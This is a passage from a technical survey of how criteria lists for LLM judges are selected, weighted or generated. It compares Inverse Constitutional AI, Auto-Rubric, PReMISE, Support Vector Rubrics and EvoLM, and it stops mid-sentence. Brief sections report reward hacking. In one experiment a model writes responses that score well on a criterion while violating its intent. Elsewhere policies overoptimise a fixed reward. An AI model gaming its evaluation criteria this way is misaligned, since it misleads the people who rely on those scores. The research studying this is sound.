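Suppose the weights for L have been fitted, and let gⱼ be the derivative of the log-likelihood l with respect to the weight of a new criterion j. The downward curvature of l is at most M, so adding j alone raises l by at least gⱼ²/(2M). The curvature is also at least m, so adding all of S raises l by at most Σ gⱼ²/(2m). Summing the first bound over S and dividing by the second gives γ ≥ m/M.

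This guarantee covers the weighted vote, which is a logistic regression and so has a concave log-likelihood. The guarantee weakens as the criteria's votes overlap more. Suppose every criterion always votes +1 or −1, and the average product of any two criteria's votes is ρ, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. While the weights are small, M is N/4 and m is (1 − ρ)N/4, so γ is at least 1 − ρ. Greedy selection is then guaranteed at least 59% of the best gain at ρ = 0.1, but only 18% at ρ = 0.8. Large weights weaken the bound further, because the log-likelihood flattens as probabilities approach 0 or 1. A penalty on large weights keeps m above zero.

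Elenberg and colleagues show with a small linear regression that heavy overlap between variables can make greedy selection fail. In one version, the first variable explains none of the outcome alone, the second explains 1%, and the third 4%. The first two together explain all of it, because the first measures almost exactly the irrelevant part of the second. Greedy selection chooses the third and then the second, which together explain 4.9%. Criteria could behave similarly. If votes on "is more detailed" mostly follow length, subtracting the votes on "is longer" might leave a good measure of substance, even if length alone predicts nothing.

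But a weighted vote doesn't solve the brevity problem. The criterion "check whether the user asked for brevity" never favors either answer, so its vote is always zero, whatever its weight. The guarantee compares greedy selection only with the best weighted vote that the pool allows, and a judge might do much better with the same criteria.

When the ratio γ is bounded, the search can also test fewer sets. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (Khanna, Elenberg and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version that tries only a random sample of candidates at each step. To choose k of d candidates, it samples about (d/k) log(1/δ) per step, and its expected gain is at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) − δ of the best possible gain. With 100 candidates, a list of 30 and δ = 0.1, it tries 8 candidates per step and 240 sets in all. If the judge had to reread each set, this would take 120,000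 calls instead of 1.28 million, but such a judge provides no bound on γ.

### Why the guarantee excludes a judge that reads the whole list

The proof requires the log-likelihood to be a concave function of weights, one per criterion, but a judge that reads the whole list has no such weights. Its probability for a pair can change in any way when the list changes, as the brevity example shows, so γ is not guaranteed to be above zero.

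Adding a criterion to the list may even lower the likelihood. In a weighted vote, a new criterion can't lower the maximum likelihood on the training pairs, because setting its weight to zero restores the old fit. A judge that reads the criteria in its prompt has no equivalent weight to set to zero. Xie and colleagues warn that simply joining all the candidate criteria into one list introduces noise and makes the judge less stable.

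*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures how much the other criteria on a list affect the verdict on each one. Judges rated single responses against up to ten criteria, first in separate calls and then in one call. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of responses. Random variation can't explain these differences, because repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time.

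The effect was larger for longer lists. On scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Even criteria taken from unrelated conversations changed the verdicts. However, joint judging was not clearly less accurate. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83.0% of verdicts when judging separately and 81.5% jointly, while a smaller Llama model agreed slightly more often when judging jointly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also finds a clear difference in accuracy between the two modes for only some combinations of judge and dataset.

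The search therefore can't rely on 50,000 stored votes to predict what a judge will do with a list of 30 criteria. Interference also rules out collecting the votes on all 100 criteria in one call per pair to reduce the number of calls, because each vote would then depend on the other 99 criteria, most of which won't be on the final list.

A weighted vote seems a better choice than a judge that reads the list of criteria when developers expect to search extensively. With the refined criteria from the previous section, even an unweighted majority vote came within about one percentage point of the judge's accuracy, and adding up stored votes reduces the computation needed for the search by a factor of about 26. The judge is worth the extra computation mainly if the criteria depend heavily on one another.

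### Noisy pairs

Even a perfect search could return a poor criteria set, because it would optimise the fit to one particular sample of choices. Suppose 2,565 unrelated sets all have a true accuracy of 65%. On 500 pairs, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and the highest will typically be about 72%. The sets in a greedy search share most of their criteria, so luck inflates their best score less. But the inflation can still be substantial. The majority vote in the previous section lost 8.8 points on new pairs.

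A standard inequality shows how many pairs would be enough. To be 95% sure that the measured accuracy of every one of K sets is within ε of its true accuracy, it is sufficient to have:

N = log(40K) / (2ε²)

For an error of five points, this gives about 12,500 pairs for all 2.9 × 10²⁵ lists of 30, and about 18,500 for the 3.4 × 10³⁸ lists of 20 from a pool of 711. The number of pairs grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so a pool too large to search exhaustively can still need only a feasible amount of data. The formula is pessimistic because it treats the sets as if they had nothing in common. It also applies to accuracy and not directly to the log-likelihood, where one confident mistake can outweigh many correct predictions.

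Longer lists of criteria make overfitting worse. In a simulation by Elenberg and colleagues, greedy methods used 600 examples to select from 200 variables, only 50 of which affected the outcome. The methods began to fit noise after about 50 steps. If developers refit the weights each time they add a criterion, the training likelihood never falls, so they need separate pairs to decide when to stop.

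Using fewer pairs saves judge calls but adds noise. Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using prompts that answer mathematics and science questions. An unoptimised prompt averaged 62.0% on the test questions. Optimising on random samples of the available questions raised this to 66.3%, and samples half that size or smaller gave 65.7%. Choosing the sample carefully helped in some cases, but one of the four selection methods did worse on average than random choice. Small samples may work less well for preference pairs, where the recorded answer is often one person's opinion.

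### No fixed pool

These counts and guarantees assume that someone has already written the candidate criteria, but the objective includes every criterion that anyone could write. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words. Almost all are nonsense, but no procedure can list the sensible ones and confirm that the list is complete. Greedy selection can therefore guarantee a share of the best gain available from the candidate pool, but not of the best gain available from all possible criteria.

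The limits of the candidate pool can matter as much as how criteria are selected from it. In the legal tasks of Karkehabadi and colleagues, the full pool missed 12.4% of the experts' criteria, which no selection method could have recovered. Searching the documents in new ways, such as going through the contracts clause by clause or following one company across several files, raised coverage by 6 to 10 points. Generating more candidates with the existing methods raised it by at most 1.5 points.

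Wording enlarges the search space further, because two criteria with the same meaning can produce different scores. *PReMISE* compared judges' scores under original and paraphrased criteria from six sources. Even for the most stable source, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.70. If each of the 100 candidates had five wordings, every list of 30 would have 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, versions.

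A larger pool can also make selection easier. The single criterion "prefer the longer answer unless the user asked for brevity" can replace the two criteria in the earlier example. It gains 58.8 by itself, so greedy selection would take it at the first step, and a weighted vote could use it too. The refined criteria in the previous section often contain such exceptions. But someone has to think of the exception first. One hundred criteria allow 9,900 combinations of the form "A unless B", and testing each on 500 pairs would take almost five million judge calls.

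## Selecting criteria by counting correct verdicts

Most methods for fitting criteria never compute the preference likelihood. They count the pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the annotator's choice, and look for the criteria set with the highest count:

maximise over R, drawn from a pool of candidates:  Σᵢ 1[the judge with criteria R is right on pair i]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum divided by N is the reconstruction accuracy. Findeis and colleagues used this measure in 2024, and Xie and colleagues did so in 2025.

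### When counting gives the same answer

Suppose a verdict differs from the recorded choice with the same probability ε on every pair, whatever the criteria. The judge then gives the preferred output a probability of 1 − ε when its verdict is right and ε when it is wrong. With c correct verdicts out of N:

log-likelihood = c log(1 − ε) + (N − c) log ε = N log ε + c log((1 − ε)/ε)

The term N log ε is the same for every criteria set, and the multiplier of c is positive if ε is below one half. Each additional correct verdict therefore raises the log-likelihood by a fixed amount (1.386 at ε = 0.2), so the set with the most correct verdicts has the highest likelihood.

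The ranking stays the same if developers fit ε separately for each set, as long as every set is right on more than half the pairs. If a set is right on fewer than half, its best ε exceeds 0.5, which amounts to reversing the judge's verdicts. A set that is right on 30% of pairs then has the same likelihood as one that is right on 70%.

If the error rate varies between pairs, the log-likelihood becomes a weighted count of correct verdicts, in which pair i has weight log((1 − εᵢ)/εᵢ). A close pair with an error rate of 45% has a weight of 0.20, and a clear pair with an error rate of 5% has a weight of 2.94. A change to the criteria that corrects the verdicts on ten close pairs but makes the verdict on one clear pair wrong raises the number of correct verdicts by nine and lowers the log-likelihood by 0.94.

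### When it gives a different answer

Once the judge supplies probabilities, accuracy and likelihood can rank two criteria sets in opposite orders. Fitting a temperature resolved the disagreement in an earlier example, but it doesn't always:

| Set | Probability of the preferred output | Correct | Log-likelihood | With fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 on nine pairs, 0.001 on one | 9 of 10 | −7.0 | −4.1 |
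| B | 0.8 on eight pairs, 0.4 on two | 8 of 10 | −3.6 | −2.8 |

Set A has the higher accuracy, but its one mistake contributes −6.9 to its log-likelihood. Fitting a temperature narrows the gap between the sets but doesn't close it, because the judge is more confident in that mistake than in any of its correct verdicts. If developers keep only the verdicts and fit a constant error rate to each set, A scores higher, with a log-likelihood of −3.25 against −5.00 for B.

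Which ranking to trust depends on whether the judge's probability of 0.001 is calibrated. A calibrated judge that is 99.9% sure is wrong once in a thousand pairs, so one such mistake in ten pairs is strong evidence against the criteria. If the judge is as overconfident as Landesberg's, though, the penalty mostly reflects its overconfidence, and counting correct verdicts is safer.

Counting is also coarse. On 70 pairs, accuracy moves in steps of 1.4 percentage points, so many criteria sets will tie.

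### Testing each criterion against the labels

Inverse Constitutional AI, the method of Findeis and colleagues, is the origin of this approach. In constitutional AI, a technique from Anthropic, a language model gives feedback on outputs according to a written list of principles. The inverse method starts from the feedback and recovers a list, in five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes short rules that could explain the choice. By default it does this with two prompts, one of which asks for rules that pick out bad outputs, because a single prompt rarely produces both kinds.
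2. An embedding model converts each rule to a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups rules with similar vectors.
3. The method keeps one rule from each cluster, at random.
4. A language model applies every remaining rule to every pair and answers that the rule favors the first output, favors the second, or isn't relevant. One call covers several rules.
5. The method discards rules that don't help and rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

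The last step scores rules one at a time, although the final judge reads them as a list. No step chooses between sets of rules by their accuracy. Subtracting incorrect votes from correct ones can also rank rules differently than the likelihood does when rules abstain. Suppose one rule is right on 40 pairs and wrong on 20, and another is right on 18 and wrong on 2. The net counts are 20 and 16, so the broader rule ranks higher. But if each rule has its own fitted error rate, and pairs on which it abstains get probability 0.5, the broader rule improves the log-likelihood by 3.4 and the narrower one by 7.4.

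Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, using 65 pairs to find the rules and 65 others to test them. GPT-4o matched 72.6% of the annotators' choices with its default prompt and 68.5% with the extracted rules, so the rules lowered agreement by about four points on the original labels. The researchers then reversed every label. Agreement was 26.9% with the default prompt and 66.4% with rules extracted from the reversed labels. The rules therefore carry information from the labels and do not just restate the judge's preferences. Reversing the default judge's verdicts would have raised agreement to 72.3%, but that works only when the labels are the exact opposite of what the judge prefers.

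Testing the rules against the labels was essential. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the last two steps and picked rules at random from the clusters, agreement with the reversed labels fell from 66.4% to 40.8%. On three small synthetic datasets, agreement fell by 23 to 53 points. Using one generation prompt instead of two barely changed agreement with the reversed labels (65.9%), and keeping duplicate rules raised it to 70.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

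A rule can pass the test even if annotators did not follow it. In three of six runs on the original AlpacaEval labels, the extracted list included a rule favoring verbose or redundant responses. Findeis and colleagues doubt that annotators consciously preferred redundancy, but the rule matched enough of their choices to pass the test. This is a useful warning for anyone who plans to train on the data.

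*PReMISE* shows how much it matters which output a criterion favors. Its basic version prioritizes criteria that came from many pairs, whichever output they favor. The repaired version adds the test from the previous section, which drops criteria that don't usually favor the preferred output. This raised average accuracy over four datasets, three judges and two prompt formats from 65.0% to 68.6% without adding any criteria. Most of the improvement came from UltraFeedback. With DeepSeek-V3 giving direct verdicts, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 82.7% on that dataset and by less than two points on each of the others.

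### Selecting for variety

Auto-Rubric, the method of Xie and colleagues, uses the labels earlier. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria to explain the annotator's choice, and a judge applies them to the same pair. If the verdict is wrong, the model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, a dataset with human labels, the share of pairs whose own criteria gave the right verdict rose from 86.1% to 95.8% over these rounds. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, it rose from 93.9% to 99.2%.

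High accuracy is expected here, because criteria written for one pair can describe details found only in that pair, so it is weak evidence about other pairs. Used alone, each of the five headings in the final criteria set matched the annotator's choice in only 59% to 68% of the test pairs where it favored one output over the other.

The method then selects a smaller set from the pool. An embedding model converts each criterion to a vector, and the vectors form the columns of a matrix E. The coding rate measures how much space they span:

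C(R) = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

Here |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5 (it is unrelated to the error rate above). The entries of EᵀE measure the similarity of each two criteria, and the determinant is larger when the criteria are less alike. For vectors of length 1:

| Criteria in the set | Coding rate |
|---|---|
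| One criterion | 0.805 |
| Two copies of it | 0.805 |
| Two unrelated criteria | 1.099 |
| Two unrelated criteria and a copy of one | 1.073 |

Adding a duplicate to a single criterion leaves the rate unchanged, and adding one to the larger set lowers it slightly, because dividing by |R| shrinks every entry as the set grows. The method greedily adds the criterion that raises the rate most, and stops when the gain is too small. It processes the data in batches of ten pairs and ends after two consecutive batches with little gain. On HelpSteer3 it ended after seven batches (70 pairs) with about 60 criteria, which a final step arranged under the five headings.

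The formula doesn't use the labels, which affect the result only through the pool. If someone reversed every label after the pool was complete, the method would select the same criteria. Xie and colleagues state the objective as a count of correct verdicts, but the algorithm never computes that count for a set of criteria across the dataset. The figure of 70 pairs marks the point where new criteria stopped adding variety, but more data might still have improved accuracy.

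Selecting for variety still helps in the ablations with Qwen3-32B as the judge. RM-Bench tests reward models, focusing on subtle errors and style.

| Version | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 75.55% | 85.67% |
| Full method | 82.27% | 88.11% |
| Criteria never revised | 79.84% | 86.07% |
| Criteria revised without checking the verdict | 81.98% | 85.79% |
| Random selection from the pool | 79.11% | 86.80% |
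| Plain list without headings | 81.14% | 87.41% |

Selecting criteria at random gives about half of the full method's gain over using no criteria, and selecting for variety gives the rest. The table doesn't include selection by accuracy on the pairs, which would show how much the formula loses by ignoring the labels. Checking verdicts during revision clearly helps on RM-Bench. On RewardBench 2 it adds only 0.29 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.35 between repeated runs of the whole method.

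### How much the selected criteria add

Xie and colleagues also ran Inverse Constitutional AI with the same judges. The table gives average accuracy over RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Auto-Rubric's criteria come from HelpSteer3.

| Judge | No criteria | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.84% | 84.45% | 84.60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.95% | 85.55% | 84.57% |
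| Qwen3-32B | 82.47% | 83.54% | 86.26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.04% | 89.15% | 89.30% |
| GPT-4o | 75.33% | 76.21% | 79.30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.33% | 87.75% | 88.85% |

Both methods beat the plain judge in every row, Auto-Rubric by an average of 2.8 points and the older method by 1.8. Auto-Rubric's lead over the older method is less consistent. It is only 0.15 points with Qwen3-8B, the judge that Xie and colleagues emphasise, and the older method is ahead with Qwen3-14B. Auto-Rubric's lead with Qwen3-32B comes almost entirely from JudgeBench, which has just 350 pairs.

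Auto-Rubric's criteria, derived from 70 preference pairs, raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 from 74.37% to 80.91%. A Skywork reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues describe this as about a 370,000-fold reduction in data, but the 70 pairs account only for Qwen3-8B's improvement, and most of its ability came from its original training. The judge also took a majority vote over ten runs. The strongest Skywork model in the comparison, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, averaged 90.93% on the four benchmarks, well above any of these judges.

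An independent test found much smaller benefits. *PReMISE* ran the competing methods on 1,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, then measured accuracy on 3,000 other pairs from the same dataset. These are the averages when the judge read the criteria and gave one verdict:

| Criteria | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3-32B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.3% | 66.4% | 68.2% |
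| Inverse Constitutional AI | 67.4% | 69.9% | 67.0% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 68.1% | 70.3% | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| *PReMISE*, basic | 65.2% | 67.9% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
| *PReMISE*, repaired | 68.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 68.3% |

The basic version of *PReMISE* does worse than using no criteria, and every other method scores within 0.2 points of using none. The repair mostly removes criteria that were leading the judge to wrong verdicts.

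The test data probably explain part of the disagreement with Xie and colleagues. Their largest gain with Qwen3-32B, from 56.9% to 82.4%, was on a RewardBench 2 subset of ambiguous cases, while the gain on mathematics was 0.6 points. Ordinary preference datasets also contain noisy labels that no criteria can predict. The criteria may have differed too. In the *PReMISE* test, fewer than one of Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria (3%) applied to a typical UltraFeedback prompt, so the judge must have relied almost entirely on its own preferences. The five headings that Xie and colleagues obtained were much broader, and each favored one of the two outputs in 72% to 98% of test pairs.

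Accuracy also doesn't measure how easily someone could exploit the criteria. *PReMISE* had one model write responses that aimed for a high score on a criterion while violating its intent, and another model check whether they did. The attack succeeded in 46.4% of attempts against the basic criteria. Adding conditions and exceptions reduced this to 36.0% but barely changed accuracy (65.0% before and 64.9% after), so a search that counts correct verdicts would not favor the safer wording. The attack success rates are approximate, because a small human review confirmed only about 73% of the responses the checking model flagged.

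Xie and colleagues also used their judge to train a policy. The judge labeled pairs of responses to real user prompts, and they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those labels with DPO. The numbers are win rates against a fixed baseline. The adjusted columns correct for style on Arena-Hard and for length on AlpacaEval.

| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard | Adjusted | AlpacaEval | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
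| Before DPO | 51.3% | 42.8% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| Judge with Auto-Rubric's criteria | 54.2% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 42.2% |

The Skywork labels gave slightly higher raw win rates. After adjustment, the criteria led by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard and 0.7 on AlpacaEval, possibly because criteria about clarity and concision discouraged padding. Xie and colleagues took the other results from an earlier paper without rerunning them, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

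### Learning weights from a margin

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Support Vector Rubrics* that models asked to write criteria tend to describe good answers in general, but a judge needs criteria that separate two answers of similar quality. They therefore score a set of criteria by its margin, or how strongly the criteria favor the preferred output, as well as by whether the verdict is right.

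For each criterion i, a judge marks both outputs pass or fail and says which is better. The difference in passes counts for −1, 0 or 1 and the direct comparison for ±0.25, which gives a number zᵢ between −1.25 and 1.25. The margin is:

F = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) wᵢ zᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the same for every prompt and can't be negative. The other factor, αᵢ(x), comes from a small neural network that takes the prompt as input and outputs zero for most criteria, so a criterion about code has no effect on a question about eggs. Suppose the network gives "answers the question asked" 0.6 and "explains the reasons" 0.4, and their weights are 2 and 0.5. If the short egg answer wins completely on the first and loses completely on the second, F is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25.

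Training minimises log(1 + e^(−F)) on each pair, plus a penalty for using near-duplicate criteria together. The first term equals −log σ(F), the negative log-likelihood of a judge that assigns probability σ(F) to the preferred output. In the egg example, that probability is 0.78 and the loss is 0.25. The method maximises the preference likelihood of a weighted vote whose weights depend on the prompt. Its name refers to support vector machines, but a standard support vector machine uses a different loss, which becomes exactly zero once the margin is large enough.

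After each round of training, the method collects the pairs with a negative or small margin, which are similar to support vectors, and uses them to find new criteria. A language model writes a plausible but worse alternative to each preferred output, then proposes criteria that would distinguish the two. The method adds these to its bank and removes criteria that have low weight, are rarely relevant, or repeat others. After three rounds on about 36,600 pairs from HelpSteer3, the bank held roughly 1,000 criteria, of which the judge uses six for any one prompt.

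The main test was RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs with misleading surface features and human-written criteria for each prompt. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy was 55.2% without criteria, 59.0% with criteria the judge wrote itself, 82.8% with the learned bank and 83.1% with the human criteria. With the same bank, four other judges scored between 77.4% and 82.4%. The bank made little difference on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, where accuracy averaged 87.2% with it and 87.0% without criteria.

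This contrast fits the results of the other methods. Criteria help a lot where the judge's own preferences conflict with the labels, as with the reversed AlpacaEval labels or the pairs in RubricBench. They can add little when the judge already agrees with the labels as often as it does on general benchmarks.

Giving the six selected criteria equal weight instead of their learned weights lowered accuracy on RubricBench from 82.8% to 64.3%. Weighting mattered less in an earlier section, where the choice between sensible methods changed accuracy by two or three points. This may be because the earlier criteria were written for each prompt, whereas the network picks its six from a general bank, and some of them may barely apply.

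### Whether generation or selection is the bottleneck

A criteria set may lack good criteria because nobody proposed them or because the method failed to select them. Karkehabadi and colleagues separated these causes in their study of legal documents, where each pool held 336 to 478 candidate criteria. The table shows what share of the experts' criteria a shorter list covers.

| Length of list | Ranked without the experts' criteria | Chosen with them | Gap in points |
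|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% | 36.8 |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% | 57.3 |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% | 52.7 |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% | 15.4 |

At a length of 60, selection lost over four times as much as generation. Having a language model prune the pool lowered F1, a combined measure of coverage and precision, by 0.098, while removing the 30% of candidates that were repeated least raised it by 0.066.

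The gap overstates what a better selection method could recover, because the comparison list was chosen using the correct answers. The study also covers only four test tasks, and the same model generated the candidates and judged which of them matched the experts' criteria. The study's ranking rule favors repetition, so a rule that favors variety, like Auto-Rubric's, might do better on these pools.

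With preference pairs, selection also seems to matter more than generation, though the evidence is less decisive. For Inverse Constitutional AI, random selection lowered the score on the reversed labels by 25.6 points, and simpler generation lowered it by 0.5. For Support Vector Rubrics, equal weights lowered the score by 18.5 points, and proposing criteria by asking what makes a good response lowered it by 9.3. For Auto-Rubric, random selection lowered the score more than using unrevised criteria did on RewardBench 2 (3.2 points against 2.4), but less on RM-Bench (1.3 against 2.0). These comparisons are somewhat biased towards selection, because most of them replace it with chance or equal weights but make a milder change to generation.

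A criterion missing from the pool can still decide a verdict. In one RubricBench case, a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction. The judge using the learned criteria preferred a tidy list of suggestions to the rewritten text. Sun and colleagues found that this happened because the bank had no criterion for whether a response performs the task at all. The human criteria for that prompt included one, and the judge that used them chose correctly.

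## Training a model to write criteria

A bank of criteria is limited to those proposed before the prompt arrived, but a criteria generator writes new ones for each prompt. Training a generator also avoids searching over sets of criteria. The generator assigns a probability to every set it could write, and these probabilities change smoothly with its weights, so developers can train it by gradient ascent even though the criteria are text. The adjustable part Φ is then a network's weights again, and the criteria are its output.

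### A lower bound on the likelihood

EvoLM, the method of Li and colleagues from the first section, treats the criteria set as a hidden variable, meaning something that influenced the choice but that nobody recorded. Let g₀(R ∣ x) be the probability that the untrained generator writes the set R for prompt x. The probability of the recorded preference is then an average over everything it might write:

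P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ ∣ x) = Σ_R g₀(R ∣ x) P_R(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ ∣ x)

Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over all possible texts. To get something computable, let g be the generator during training, and multiply and divide each term by g(R ∣ x):

log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ ∣ x) = log Σ_R g(R ∣ x) · [g₀(R ∣ x) / g(R ∣ x)] · P_R(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ ∣ x)

The right side is now the logarithm of an average under g. The graph of the logarithm bends downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives:

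log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ ∣ x) ≥ Σ_R g(R ∣ x) log P_R(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ ∣ x) − KL(g ‖ g₀)

The first term is the average log-probability of the preferred output when g writes the criteria. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far training has moved the generator from its starting point. (Li and colleagues also include the probability of writing the two answers on the left, which the generator's training can't affect.)

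Suppose the generator can write only the two one-criterion sets from the egg example in the first section. The short answer has a probability of 0.8 under "prefer the answer that gives the user what they asked for" and 0.3 under "prefer the more detailed answer". If the untrained generator writes each set half the time, the short answer's overall probability is 0.55, whose logarithm is −0.598.

| Share of the first set under g | Average log-probability | KL | Bound |
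|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (untrained) | −0.714 | 0 | −0.714 |
| 73% | −0.491 | 0.107 | −0.598 |
| 100% | −0.223 | 0.693 | −0.916 |

The bound is exact when the model writes the first set 73% of the time, which is the posterior probability that this set is the hidden one given the annotator's choice. Always writing the better set lowers the bound, because the KL term then increases by more than the first term does.

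EvoLM multiplies the KL term by 0.001. A penalty this small does little to keep the generator close to its original distribution, so always writing the better set is almost optimal. The objective also no longer bounds the likelihood under the untrained generator. By Jensen's inequality, it still bounds the log-likelihood of a judge that uses the trained generator's criteria, which is arguably the more useful quantity. Shan and Shao describe reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward, as overfitting to a single brittle criteria set. A generator that always writes the same set does not protect against this.

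### A gradient without differentiating text

Write A(R) for log P_R(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ ∣ x), the judge's log-probability for the preferred output. The derivative of g equals g times the derivative of log g, so the gradient of the first term is:

∇ Σ_R g(R ∣ x) A(R) = Σ_R g(R ∣ x) A(R) ∇ log g(R ∣ x)

The right side is again an average under g, which developers can estimate by sampling a few criteria sets. The gradient acts only on the generator's log-probabilities, which ordinary backpropagation can differentiate. The judge contributes only a number, A(R), so it can be a closed model accessed through an interface. This method is called a policy gradient, and here the "policy" is the generator.

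EvoLM uses a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator writes eight criteria sets for a prompt, the judge scores both answers under each set, and the method compares each set's reward with the group's average. In the egg example, rewards of −0.223 and −1.204 average −0.714, so the update makes every word of the first set more probable and every word of the second less probable. If all eight sets earn the same reward, the group gives no direction for the update, so EvoLM discards the group and samples another prompt.

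The reward goes to the whole set of criteria, so training can reinforce two criteria that help only in combination, which greedy selection would miss. But the generator first has to write them together by chance, because a policy gradient can't reinforce what the generator never samples.

### A generator that sees only the prompt

The posterior depends on which answer won. In the example, the first set has a posterior probability of 0.73 if the annotator chose the short answer and 0.22 if the annotator chose the essay. EvoLM's generator reads only the prompt, so it has one distribution for both cases and can't match both posteriors. It also can't write a criterion about a detail that separates two particular answers.

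If the generator were given the preference label, it could write criteria that just describe the preferred answer, and the judge would then reproduce the label even if it was wrong. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses the preference only as a reward, not as an input, so that one set of criteria applies to every answer to a prompt and each answer gets a single score. The paper also notes that criteria can separate two answers well without being faithful to the task, and it measures separation and faithfulness separately.

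*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to write criteria after reading both responses. The generator learns by imitating about 3,000 criteria sets that a larger model derived from labeled pairs. Using the generator's criteria, an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8% on three reward benchmarks without further training, and 87.0% after fine-tuning. The drawback is that ranking eight answers to one prompt by comparing every pair would take 28 criteria sets, instead of the one needed when criteria are written from the prompt alone.

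### What EvoLM optimises in practice

The derivation calls for a reward of log σ(m), where m is the margin, the judge's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other. Li and colleagues replace it with:

reward = 0.7 × m + 0.3 × (1 if the criteria set has a valid format, otherwise 0)

With scores from 0 to 1, log σ(m) ranges only from −1.31 to −0.31. Its slope falls from 0.73 at m = −1 to 0.27 at m = 1, so the same increase in m adds more reward when the pair is ranked wrongly than when it is already ranked correctly, whereas the linear reward adds the same amount in both cases.

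The linear reward also does not reward calibration. If 60% of people prefer an answer, the expected log-likelihood is highest at a margin of 0.405, where the sigmoid equals 0.6. The expected margin reward keeps rising up to a margin of 1, where the average log loss is 0.713, slightly worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. But for a single recorded choice, both rewards rank the eight sampled sets in the same order, so the practical difference may be small.

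The format term checks that the output is machine-readable, with at least two criteria and positive weights that sum to about 1. It has no counterpart in the likelihood. Other methods replace the likelihood with different rewards. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* gives a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, including for ties. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an adjustable setting for how sharply the reward responds to scores.

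In the main experiment, one Qwen3-8B model serves as both generator and policy, with different prompts for the two roles. The judge is a frozen Qwen3-1.7B. Training alternates between 50 steps for the policy and 50 for the generator, using prompts from a pool of about 271,000. Each preference pair consists of an answer from the current policy, treated as preferred, and one from 20 to 100 policy steps earlier.

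Training made the criteria more specific. Between steps 100 and 1,000, their average length rose from 59 to 112 characters, and the share that named a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the trained generator put 80% of the weight on whether the answer is 144. The small judge can then look for that number instead of checking a proof. But the generator must solve the problem first, and if it gets the wrong answer, the criterion will reward that answer.

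Much of this strategy comes from the prompt, although Li and colleagues describe it as something the generator learned. The instructions suggest a "dealbreaker" criterion of the form "the answer is equivalent to XXX", with a weight such as 0.8. The heaviest criterion's weight averaged 0.68 with an untrained generator and 0.64 after training, so training didn't cause the weight to concentrate on one criterion.

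### Whether the trained generator makes a better policy

Li and colleagues trained the same policy with each of several rewards and averaged its scores on twelve benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. The table also gives each reward's accuracy on RewardBench 2, where most items require picking the best of four answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Source of the reward | RewardBench 2 | Policy average |
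|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 86.4% | 59.7% |
| Criteria from GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 66.7% |
| Criteria from untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Generator trained first, then the policy | 46.0–47.2% | 68.0–68.3% |
| EvoLM, both trained in alternation | 46.0% | 69.3% |

The reward model is by far the most accurate judge but produces the worst policy. Li and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, in which the policy learns to exploit a fixed reward (the next section covers other evidence). The comparison leaves out the policy before training, so it doesn't show how much each reward improved or damaged the model.

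The benefit of training the generator is much less clear. EvoLM's policy beats the policy trained with criteria from an untrained Qwen3-8B by 1.8 points on average, but the entire lead comes from two code benchmarks. On the other ten benchmarks, the policy with the untrained generator is ahead by about 0.2 points. With OLMo-3-7B in place of Qwen3-8B, the averages are 64.0% with a trained generator and 63.9% with an untrained one.

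The ablation of the reward points the same way:

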